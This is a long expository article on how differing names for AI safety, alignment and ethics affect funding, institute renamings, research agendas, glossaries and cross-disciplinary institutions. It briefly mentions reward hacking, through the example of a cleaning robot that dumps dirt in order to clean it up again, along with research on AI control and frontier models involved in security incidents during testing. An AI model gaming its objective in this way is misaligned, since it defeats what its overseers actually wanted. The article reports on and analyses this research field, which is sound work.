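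People write about which goals AI should have, often as AI ethics. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's much-cited 2020 paper on which values AI should follow appeared in *Minds and Machines* with "alignment" in its title. In December 2026, Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026) drew attention to a new preprint on how AI systems interact with human values. The preprint describes alignment as a problem in AI ethics and adds a category of "debatable alignment" between alignment and misalignment. These examples show that the ambiguous word hasn't stopped people from working on goals, though they don't show how hard such papers are to publish. A newcomer who looked only at machine-learning conferences might not know that this work exists. Clearer names would help with that, but they would help less with a student who needs a publication within a year and can see that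 the other half of the problem comes with a benchmark.

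## Does the choice of name affect who gets funded?

A project's name can affect whether it qualifies for a grant, whether people count the money as AI safety spending, and which researchers it competes with. No study has isolated the effect of terminology on AI safety funding, but funders publish their calls for proposals and the grants they award. The nearest thing to a natural experiment came in 2025, when the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

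### What funders ask for and what they pay for

The first big grants competition for this work was open to nearly all the fields. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, offered universities and other non-profits about $6 million for research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" (*Grants RFP Overview*, 2015). The sample topics included verification, machine ethics, legal liability and the effect of AI on jobs, but projects on other topics could qualify.

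The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 winning teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. They were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000. Alex Aiken planned to build software that came with formal proofs of its correctness. Vincent Conitzer's team wanted an AI that could make plausible moral judgments, which is machine ethics, though not under that name. Seth Baum proposed to use fault trees, a tool from safety engineering, to study how people might build superhuman AI. Peter Asaro worked on liability, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on alignment. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a policy research centre under Nick Bostrom.

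This was a lot of money for the subject at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's existing institute at Oxford at about $1 million each.

Some winners used the funder's words. Conitzer's team hoped for systems that would act ethically, "thereby being more robust and beneficial", and Asaro's summary used the same two adjectives. Applicants who know about a competition can easily describe their work in its terms. A name is a bigger obstacle for people who never hear of the competition or don't realise that it covers them.

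Despite the broad wording, the institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to greatly exceed its current abilities, which favoured Fallenstein over someone who wanted to audit a bank's lending software. The list of winners also can't show whether any of the roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants lost because of how they described their work.

The US government's main programme, the National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gave "safe" a narrower meaning. It offered $20 million over two years to American universities and non-profits. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, state their assumptions about its surroundings and plan how to test the result rigorously. This suited people who already worked on verification or control engineering. According to Federal News Network, the foundation wanted to apply lessons from bridges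 and aeroplanes to software. The programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so much of the red-teaming that machine-learning conferences publish as AI safety would not have qualified.

Most of the 11 projects announced in the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for learning safely. Only two, one led from Harvard and one from UCLA, were mainly about generative AI. Yet Open Philanthropy, which gave the programme $5 million, recorded its grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", while the NSF's director spoke of the "responsible expansion and evolution of AI". The word "safety" was vague enough for the two funders to work together without sharing a concern, so its ambiguity probably helped to raise money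 here.

A funder can change what it pays for and keep the name, as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did with Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes earlier calls for mathematicians, software developers, social scientists, and teams that would use the results in energy networks or clinical trials. ARIA also planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine-learning part of the programme.

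ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that he expected many of the abilities he needed to arrive anyway. A team dedicated to developing them therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought it more likely than not that he would choose no winner. He hadn't considered stopping the competition early until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The programme now seeks teams from universities, companies and non-profits to build secure software with machine-checked proofs. A team with a plan for clinical trials could have applied to an early call but would have little chance today.

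The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched with partners in July 2025, is the most deliberate attempt to get around differences in vocabulary. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* offered £15 million to universities, non-profits and companies, typically in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and welcomed people who had never considered alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for particular disciplines and suggests that readers go straight to their own, so an economist could find a relevant question without knowing what alignment researchers call it.

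The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The fund had by then grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant was at most about £450,000. The 60 winners include a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. This suggests that outsiders will apply if a funder describes the problem in their terms. But large grants and free computing would attract applicants under almost any name.

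Researchers who missed that round may have to wait. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round in the summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

Private funders also differ in how they describe the work. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of "technical AI safety research" in 21 areas. That October, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Its name contains neither "ethics" nor "safety", though universities would classify many of the projects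 it could support as AI ethics.

| Programme | Money | Size of grant | Who could apply | What the funder wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million awarded | $100,000–$500,000 for projects; up to $1.5 million for centres | Universities and other non-profits | "Robust and beneficial" AI, with priority for advanced systems |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–24 | $20 million | Up to $1.5 million | US universities and non-profits | Learning systems with rigorous evidence of safety |
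| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Varies | Universities, companies and non-profits in the current call | Mathematical guarantees, now mostly for secure software |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million | £50,000–£1 million | Universities, non-profits and companies in many countries | Ways to prevent or contain misaligned AI |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million planned | From research expenses to money for new organisations | Individuals and organisations | Technical AI safety in 21 areas |

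### When governments change the name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. When the government founded it in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. Before the change, the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* similarly defined AI safety as protection from "present and future harms".

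According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team to study criminal misuse. In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be nearly true if the institute had done little work on bias before. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

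In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department would deal with bias, and gave the example of the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000. He also kept one topic that "security" might seem to exclude, the risk that AI models themselves, and not only people who misuse them, could cause harm.

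Critics thought the change went well beyond the name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the closer ties with the Ministry of Defence and warned that advanced AI could create security risks for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that use it.

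The institute's grants changed less than this dispute suggests. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described the first grant scheme under the new name, in March 2025, as "AI security research". But My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the scheme's priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, all of which AI safety researchers would recognise. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* offered £50,000 to £200,000 a project to universities and non-profits in the UK and abroad. The institute also continued a scheme from before the name change, and its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 of that scheme's "Systemic Safety" grants, worth up to £200,000 each. The Alignment Project followed in July.

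Researchers who worked on alignment had more money to apply for after the renaming. Those who studied bias in hiring software had less reason to approach the institute, but that was because of its new remit, which would have had the same effect under the old name.

The institute's budget doesn't show a clear effect either. DSIT (2025), the department responsible for the institute, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a cut of 9% in cash and more after inflation, but enough to "maintain current operations". In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package partly as protection against threats. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, concern had grown after models made by OpenAI and Anthropic were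 involved in security incidents during testing. These incidents explain the new money better than the change of name 20 months earlier. One case can't show whether the word "security" made the increase easier for ministers to justify.

The change was sharper in the United States. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had also dropped language from the earlier agreement that encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, and on tools for tracing where content came from.

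The instructions are good evidence that a government can change topics and vocabulary together, but they aren't evidence about grants, because NIST's partners had signed cooperative research agreements, under which an American agency can share staff and equipment but can't pay its partners. The episode also created a jingle, because the British and American governments used "bias" to mean different things. Britain's institute would no longer focus on "bias", while the American government made "ideological bias" a priority.

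In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit covered assessments of foreign AI systems and "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the old institute had also studied. At the same time, the administration was trying to cut the budget of NIST, which houses the centre, so a change in the centre's resources would be weak evidence about the effect of its name.

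In December 2025, a year after it began, the international group to which both institutes belong also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some members still use "safety" in their names. Canada's AI Safety Institute helped launch the Alignment Project, and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later, so the different names did not stop the institutes from funding the same research.

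The renamings are a weak natural experiment because ministers in both countries also changed the remit, for political reasons that could have affected funding anyway. A better test would compare an institute whose government changed only its name with a similar institute elsewhere that kept its name. The British case does show that alignment research can keep its funding after a government drops the word "safety" from an institute's name.

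### How much money counts as AI safety funding?

Estimates of total spending, like counts of papers, vary with the definition used. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area and also Transformer's main funder, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on LessWrong, put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2023 at about $46 million. Its giving may have changed between the two years, but most of the gap probably comes from the categories, because Open Philanthropy also paid for policy research, training and other work outside technical alignment.

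One could reasonably put AI safety spending in the first awards from the National Science Foundation's programme at either $10.9 million or about $2 million. The larger figure includes every award because of the programme's title. The smaller includes only the two projects out of 11 that research generative AI, and assumes that all the projects received equal shares.

Government institutes make an even bigger difference. At the exchange rate in the Hürriyet report, the AI Security Institute's £66 million is about $89 million, more than seven times Transformer's figure for Open Philanthropy. Much of it pays for staff who test models. That is safety work in a broad sense, but university researchers can't apply for that money as a grant. The institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, so an analyst who searches for "safety" budgets might now overlook it, though most of its work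 is the same. Safeguarded AI has the opposite problem, because an analyst might still count all of it as AI safety when the current call is for secure software.

Adding up funding announcements also counts some money twice, because funders often support one another's programmes. ARIA and the AI Security Institute both back the Alignment Project, so its £27 million partly overlaps with their budgets. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants likewise included money that Open Philanthropy would list among its own.

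These choices affect arguments about who deserves more funding. A campaigner who wants more money for alignment can cite $12 million and call the subject neglected. A critic who thinks alignment gets too much can add spending on government institutes and philanthropists' policy grants to reach a total many times larger. A donor who compares the two numbers without checking what each includes could easily conclude that the field had grown several-fold within a year.

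### Does concern about extinction take money from present harms?

Many critics of AI safety believe that attention to human extinction diverts money and political effort from people AI already harms. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics also argue that the focus on extinction suits AI companies, which can sound responsible by talking about controlling a future superintelligence while their current products discriminate or spread falsehoods.

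Talk of extinction can reduce funding for research on AI's present harms only if both causes draw on the same limited funds and the talk changes how funders divide them. People who reject the argument that this happens usually deny that the causes share funds. They say a donor who worries about extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention or global health, not to research on facial recognition. They add that the causes can help each other, since alarm about one danger from AI may make people take the others more seriously.

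The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and asked how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

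This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not budgets. A person can worry more about one problem without worrying less about another, whereas a foundation can't give the same $1 million to two projects. Their participants also weren't the officials and wealthy donors who decide where most of the money goes, and reading a headline influences people much less than years of lobbying.

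The evidence on funding is mixed. Projects do compete for money within a single programme. The Future of Life Institute had one sum to divide among nearly 300 applicants and gave preference to work relevant to much more capable AI, so an otherwise equal project on current harms was more likely to lose. In 2025 the UK institute kept extreme risks in its scope and dropped bias. The scheme that Kyle named as an alternative had started with funding equal to less than 1% of the institute's annual budget. This gap doesn't show that the institute's money would have gone to research on bias if nobody had worried about extreme risks.

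The argument that concern about extinction diverts money from present harms is weaker across funders. Humanity AI's $500 million comes from foundations with a history of supporting civil rights, journalism and the arts, and they pledged it more than two years after extinction had become a prominent topic. It averages $100 million a year, so wealthy donors do not appear to have lost interest in how AI affects people now. Erich Grunewald looked at policy, search interest and fundraising in a 2023 LessWrong post and also found little sign that concern about extinction had displaced other concerns. But he couldn't observe what would have happened without that concern, and spending on present harms might have grown faster.

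In the American instructions, NIST deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" together, which doesn't fit a simple contest between the two groups. Researchers in the two fields may see each other as rivals, but an administration hostile to both had no reason to distinguish them. In that case, the fields would have gained more by defending each other than by competing.

### What other grant competitions show

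Studies of grants in other subjects give more evidence that crossing disciplines reduces the chance of funding than that unusual words do. Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua analysed 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years, including rejected ones, in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016). Applicants had labelled each proposal with codes for the fields it drew on. The researchers arranged these codes in a tree, so that combining two branches of physics counted as less interdisciplinary than combining physics and law. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, even after the researchers allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

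If the same is true of AI, a philosopher and a programmer applying together for money to build a moral machine would be at a disadvantage whatever they called it. Some reviewers may be unable to judge the philosophy and others the program, and giving the fields a common name would not change that. The study can't show that the panels were wrong, because combining distant fields is difficult and some of the proposals may have been weaker. It also measured distance between disciplines, not differences in terminology, although the two often go together.

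A more direct test, as with conference papers, would be to change the wording of applications and see whether reviewers' scores changed. The Alignment Project's organisers could try this on a sample of their 800 or more applications. Comparing funded and rejected applications would be less useful, because people who know a field's vocabulary tend to know its problems too.

David Markowitz's *What Words Are Worth* (2019) is the closest study of wording itself, and its results go against the usual advice to write plainly. He analysed 19,569 abstracts of projects funded by the National Science Foundation. Grants tended to be larger when the abstracts were longer, used fewer common words and expressed more certainty. Each extra word corresponded to about $372 in additional funding.

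That figure isn't a good reason to pad an application, because large projects take longer to describe, and a project that needs an expensive instrument will probably also need its technical name. All of the abstracts came from successful applications, so the study measures how much money the winners received and can't show whether their choice of words helped them win. Markowitz also didn't compare different names for the same research, so the study doesn't show whether an applicant would do better with "machine ethics" or "alignment".

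## What has been tried to make one discipline of it?

Nobody has turned these fields into a single discipline, though people have tried since at least 2015. Researchers have written joint agendas, officials have compiled glossaries, and both have helped set up conferences, societies and international reports. A few scholars have tried to settle the fields' main quarrel by arguing that it rests on a badly drawn distinction. The agendas and reports have brought in many people and some money, but the later ones cover fewer of the fields than the first did. Researchers in fault-tolerant computing had a similar problem with words and took 24 years to agree on a common set of concepts.

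### Shared agendas

The first big agenda was also the broadest. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that *AI Magazine* first published in 2015, set out work for economists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. People at a 2015 conference on the future of AI contributed to the draft, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. Its questions include which jobs AI will automate first, who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, and how such a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. The computer science comes under four headings:

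- **Verification:** how to prove that a system has certain formal properties
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted
- **Security:** how to stop outsiders from manipulating it
- **Control:** how people can keep meaningful control once it is running

The first two headings gave verifiers and machine ethicists a shared problem. A proof about an AI system has the form φ ⇒ ψ: if the system's surroundings satisfy the assumptions φ, its behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ asks for the wrong thing. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. A verifier can prove that the robot satisfies ψ, but somebody else has to notice that ψ should have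 been about the state of the floor. Russell and colleagues expected ethicists to help with this, citing Wallach and Allen's point that a moral theory is of little use in an emergency if the machine can't apply it fast enough.

The agenda's main omission is discrimination by software, which isn't among its five topics in law and ethics. Its section on economics does warn that job losses could widen race, class and gender gaps. The agenda had practical results, since the Future of Life Institute's grants of the same year went to verification, machine ethics, liability and alignment.

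*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot, was much narrower. Amodei and his co-authors wrote about accidents in machine learning and mentioned privacy, fairness and security only as related problems. But they gave machine-learning researchers five problems to run experiments on, which probably did more to recruit them than a list that began with labour economics. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, brought security back in but again gave fairness no heading. Its four headings are robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks.

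The most recent attempt, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out of a meeting in April 2025 of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It combines the *International AI Safety Report* with about a dozen other frameworks to try to include everyone's terminology. A second meeting in May 2026, with people from 13 countries, led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The new edition covers four areas: assessing risks, developing systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient when something goes wrong. The second area follows the order that safety engineers use, from specifying a system to building it and then verifying it.

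| Agenda | Main headings | Best-covered fields | Mostly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 priorities | Economics; law and ethics; verification, validity, security and control | Verification, machine ethics, law, economics, alignment | Discrimination by software |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Side effects, reward hacking, oversight, exploration, distributional shift | Machine learning | Machine ethics, fairness, law, security |
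| *Unsolved Problems*, 2021 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Machine learning, security | Fairness, law |
| Singapore, 2026 | Risk assessment, development, control, societal resilience | Machine learning, security, verification, safety engineering | Policy research, narrow systems, discrimination |

The 2026 edition covers many current harms, including sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage users' delusions. But none of its seven policy areas concerns discrimination, and it excludes "narrow" systems, which do only one kind of task. That leaves out some of the best-studied failures in ethics and verification: the hospital algorithm, the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex checked, and the face-analysis software that Buolamwini and Gebru audited.

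The Singapore meetings have been better at uniting countries and companies than disciplines. Contributors in 2026 came from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from the safety or security institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. They looked for points of broad agreement, which favours questions such as how to test a model for dangerous knowledge over those such as whose values it should follow. O'Brien and colleagues could include more topics in their survey of specialists, because nobody had to endorse the whole list. Their categories included decision theory, control theory, secure hardware and the safety of systems other than language models.

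### Near-term and long-term concerns

The 2015 agenda had separate parts for "short-term" and "long-term" priorities, and a similar distinction soon became a common way to describe two hostile camps. In 2018 Seth Baum called them "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-future AI, and "futurists", who care most about AI that could transform the world. He thought they could unite around making AI good for society, against colleagues who build it mainly for its intellectual interest. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who like Baum accepted that there were two sides, also tried to bridge them in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019.

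Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned the distinction itself. They noticed that people who used it often defined its two halves by different standards. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the single division with four dimensions:

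- **Capabilities:** does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it concern harms of every size or mainly very large ones?

Prunkl and Whittlestone needed four dimensions because people had been using "near-term" and "long-term" to answer four different questions, and the answers don't always go together. The hospital algorithm was a simple system doing well-documented harm, so most people would call it a near-term issue. But if software like it shaped who got care for decades, the effects on inequality could be very long-lasting. Someone who sorts research into two camps, one studying present systems and the other the distant future, can easily overlook that possibility. Prunkl and Whittlestone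 treat all four dimensions as matters of degree, but even if each had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations, and "near-term" and "long-term" would describe only two of them.

People might use "long-term" to refer to capabilities or impacts, while certainty and extremity are more like reasons for choosing a subject. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made an argument about certainty when he said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Open Philanthropy said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply, which is an argument about extremity. These reasons conflict because the largest possible harms are often the most speculative.

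Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of how the old distinction could mislead people. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

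As Prunkl and Whittlestone say, clearer terms would help with misunderstandings of that kind but would not resolve the underlying disagreements. Someone who believes society should help its worst-off members first has a reason to study fairness whatever anyone proves about timescales, and someone who expects very rapid progress in AI has a reason to prepare for it now.

Their proposal got some attention but doesn't seem to have changed how most people talk. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's survey of recent work, summarised the paper within months. It credits the paper with "a helpful distinction between near- and long-term" and defines each, although Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted people to stop relying on those clusters.

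### Shared vocabulary

Much of the organised work on vocabulary has come from governments and standards bodies. In March 2023 the US standards agency NIST published *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), which describes the making of a glossary for people in any industry who are trying to use AI responsibly. NIST's *Glossary* page offers a test version of the glossary as a spreadsheet, and a final version is to follow. NIST (2025) has also published a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, which it plans to update every year with help from companies, universities and the American and British AI institutes.

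The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defined 65 terms in May 2023. Six experts then asked for comments, received 34 contributions and produced a second edition with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones.

Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as "evidence of an emerging consensus". It might equally mean that nobody was interested in those terms. The experts had marked other terms as "pending" because laws and official documents had no fixed definition of them. Comments on these were set aside, although the experts themselves later reviewed those terms. The consultation therefore worked best for words that people already used similarly.

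Most of these fields use the word "robustness", which sounds less political than "safety", but they still don't agree on what it means. Russell and colleagues called AI robust if its benefits are guaranteed, so that it does what people want. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines robustness as dependability despite faults from outside the system. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms from 2022, defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". Another ISO/IEC document from the same year, which NIST quotes in its guidance on managing AI risks, requires this only "under a variety of circumstances". A system could meet that definition, but hardly any could meet the one in ISO/IEC 22989.

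The differences matter in practice. Suppose the hospital algorithm had gone on forecasting costs accurately when some of the billing records were wrong:

| Definition | Would the hospital algorithm be robust? |
|---|---|
| Its benefits are guaranteed (2015 agenda) | No, because it passed over sick Black patients |
| It is dependable despite outside faults (2004 taxonomy) | Only if forecasting costs was what the hospital wanted it to do |
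| It maintains its performance (ISO/IEC) | Yes, in those circumstances, if "performance" means accuracy about costs |
| Tiny changes to the input don't change the output (verification competitions) | Yes, if small errors in a record never changed who was selected |

An engineer could truthfully tell the hospital that its software was robust, and the hospital could take this to mean that the software was choosing the right patients.

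Officials use the new glossaries. NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites both the NIST and EU-US lists in its *Glossary of Terms* when it discusses "accountability". There is less sign that researchers have adopted them. Elham Tabassi, one of the six experts behind the EU-US list, later contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but that document has its own glossary. Bengio and colleagues note that other authors use "non-equivalent definitions" and say that their own apply only to their report.

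Even the same people have changed their terms. Russell and Tegmark, who were on the steering committee in Singapore, had used "validity" in 2015 for the question "Did I build the right system?" The 2026 glossary calls that "validation", the usual engineering term, and uses "validity" for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A search for "validity" would therefore find different subjects in the two documents. "Verification" has also become looser. In 2015 it meant giving high confidence, ideally by proof, that a system meets formal requirements, while in 2026 it includes "qualitative" reasons for thinking that a system meets its specification.

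### Shared institutions

Some organisers have tried to bring people together first and let agreement follow. AIES, which AAAI and the computing society ACM started in 2018, is one of the oldest conferences of this kind. It has published work meant for both ethics and safety researchers, including Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper. But a broad name and an open invitation weren't enough to make authors write about each other's work. Nearly all the AIES and FAccT papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined contained little or nothing about AI safety.

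Two workshop series, AISafety and SafeAI, aimed to combine short-term and long-term perspectives with ethical and legal ones, according to *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020). The organisers included John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, and people from Lockheed Martin, the Future of Life Institute and several universities.

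*AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) proposed mapping the whole field and perhaps turning the map into a "body of knowledge", a reference that sets out what members of a profession should know. It described an interactive guide with separate entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and journalists. The guide would show how one group's terms corresponded to another's, which is what someone searching with the wrong terms needs. People from more than a dozen organisations promised to help.

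The notes from their second meeting, in February 2020, also show that they hadn't settled whether ethics should be a separate category or where policy belonged. They were unsure whether the map should include artificial general intelligence, which was still hypothetical but raised some problems that existing systems already had. They also hadn't decided whether they could build on an existing classification or had to start again. They knew of at least three related efforts, from the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind and a research programme at York.

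*AI Safety Landscape* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) presented the project at a major conference on dependable computing, and an entry for the *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021) lists a plan for an online knowledge base. The workshops were still running in 2024 (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, 2024). But the map doesn't seem to have become a standard reference. The Singapore group didn't include it in its 2025 list of the frameworks it had drawn on.

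The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both names in its title. Its founders registered it as a non-profit in November 2024. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with it, IASEAI has more than 2,000 members, and its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, drew thousands of people. According to ICT4Peace, which took part, the programme included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who all warn about extinction, as well as Kate Crawford. In 2016 Crawford had called such worries a distraction from the real problems of AI. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is also an affiliate. DFKI's *IASEAI2026 Conference* describes a workshop on working across disciplines that researchers from the German AI centre ran at the second conference, in February 2026.

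IASEAI has brought together people who rarely speak at the same events, but it is too young to judge by its research. Whether people who met there go on to write papers together would be a better measure of its success than attendance. Its funding could also affect how ethics researchers see it, because the Future of Life Institute, best known for its concern with extreme risks, recommended grants to it of $1.85 million (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and $1.95 million (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026).

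The *International AI Safety Report* has more official support than any of these. Governments asked for it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It leaves the broader concerns to other bodies, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has published a preliminary report.

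The change was deliberate and followed a long consultation. Bengio wrote that careful analysis is especially useful for frontier risks because the evidence on them is so uncertain, and that a narrower report would fit better with other international work. This division of labour is reasonable, but a minister who wants to know about both AI-assisted cyberattacks and biased hiring software now needs two reports, because the one with "safety" in its title covers only the first topic.

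The 2026 report covers scams, deepfakes and effects on jobs as well as loss of control, so the new boundary doesn't follow the old line between near-term and long-term concerns. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the report's writers chose their scope by capabilities and left the timing of the impacts open. Carina Prunkl was one of the two lead writers, though that doesn't prove her earlier paper influenced the choice.

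### A taxonomy that worked

Researchers who study how computers fail once had a similar problem. Some of them worked on broken hardware, some on faulty programs and some on intruders, and they had different words for what went wrong. They eventually agreed on "dependability", which they define as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. The taxonomy that Avižienis and colleagues published in 2004 has three parts:

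- **Threats:** faults, errors and failures
- **Attributes:** availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability, with confidentiality added for security
- **Means:** preventing faults, tolerating them, removing them and forecasting them

The three threats form a chain. Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in a drug pump's software that affects only very large doses. The mistake is a fault, and it lies dormant until a nurse enters such a dose. The pump then stores a wrong number, which is an error. If the pump delivers the wrong amount to the patient, that is a failure. If a second calculation catches the wrong number in time, the pump has tolerated the fault and there is no failure. A failed pump is a fault in the hospital's larger system, so the same three terms apply at every level, from a single circuit to a whole organisation.

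The attributes include safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences, and reliability, uninterrupted correct service, which people often confuse. A pump that shuts down at the slightest sign of a fault may be safe but unreliable. Avižienis and colleagues point out that some attributes conflict in this way.

They also classify faults by eight either-or questions, such as whether a fault is in hardware or software and whether somebody caused it on purpose. They found that 31 of the 256 possible combinations of answers are likely to occur. Many of the others make no sense, since a lightning strike, for example, can't be deliberate. A researcher who says which of the 31 a technique deals with lets colleagues in other specialities see whether it could help them.

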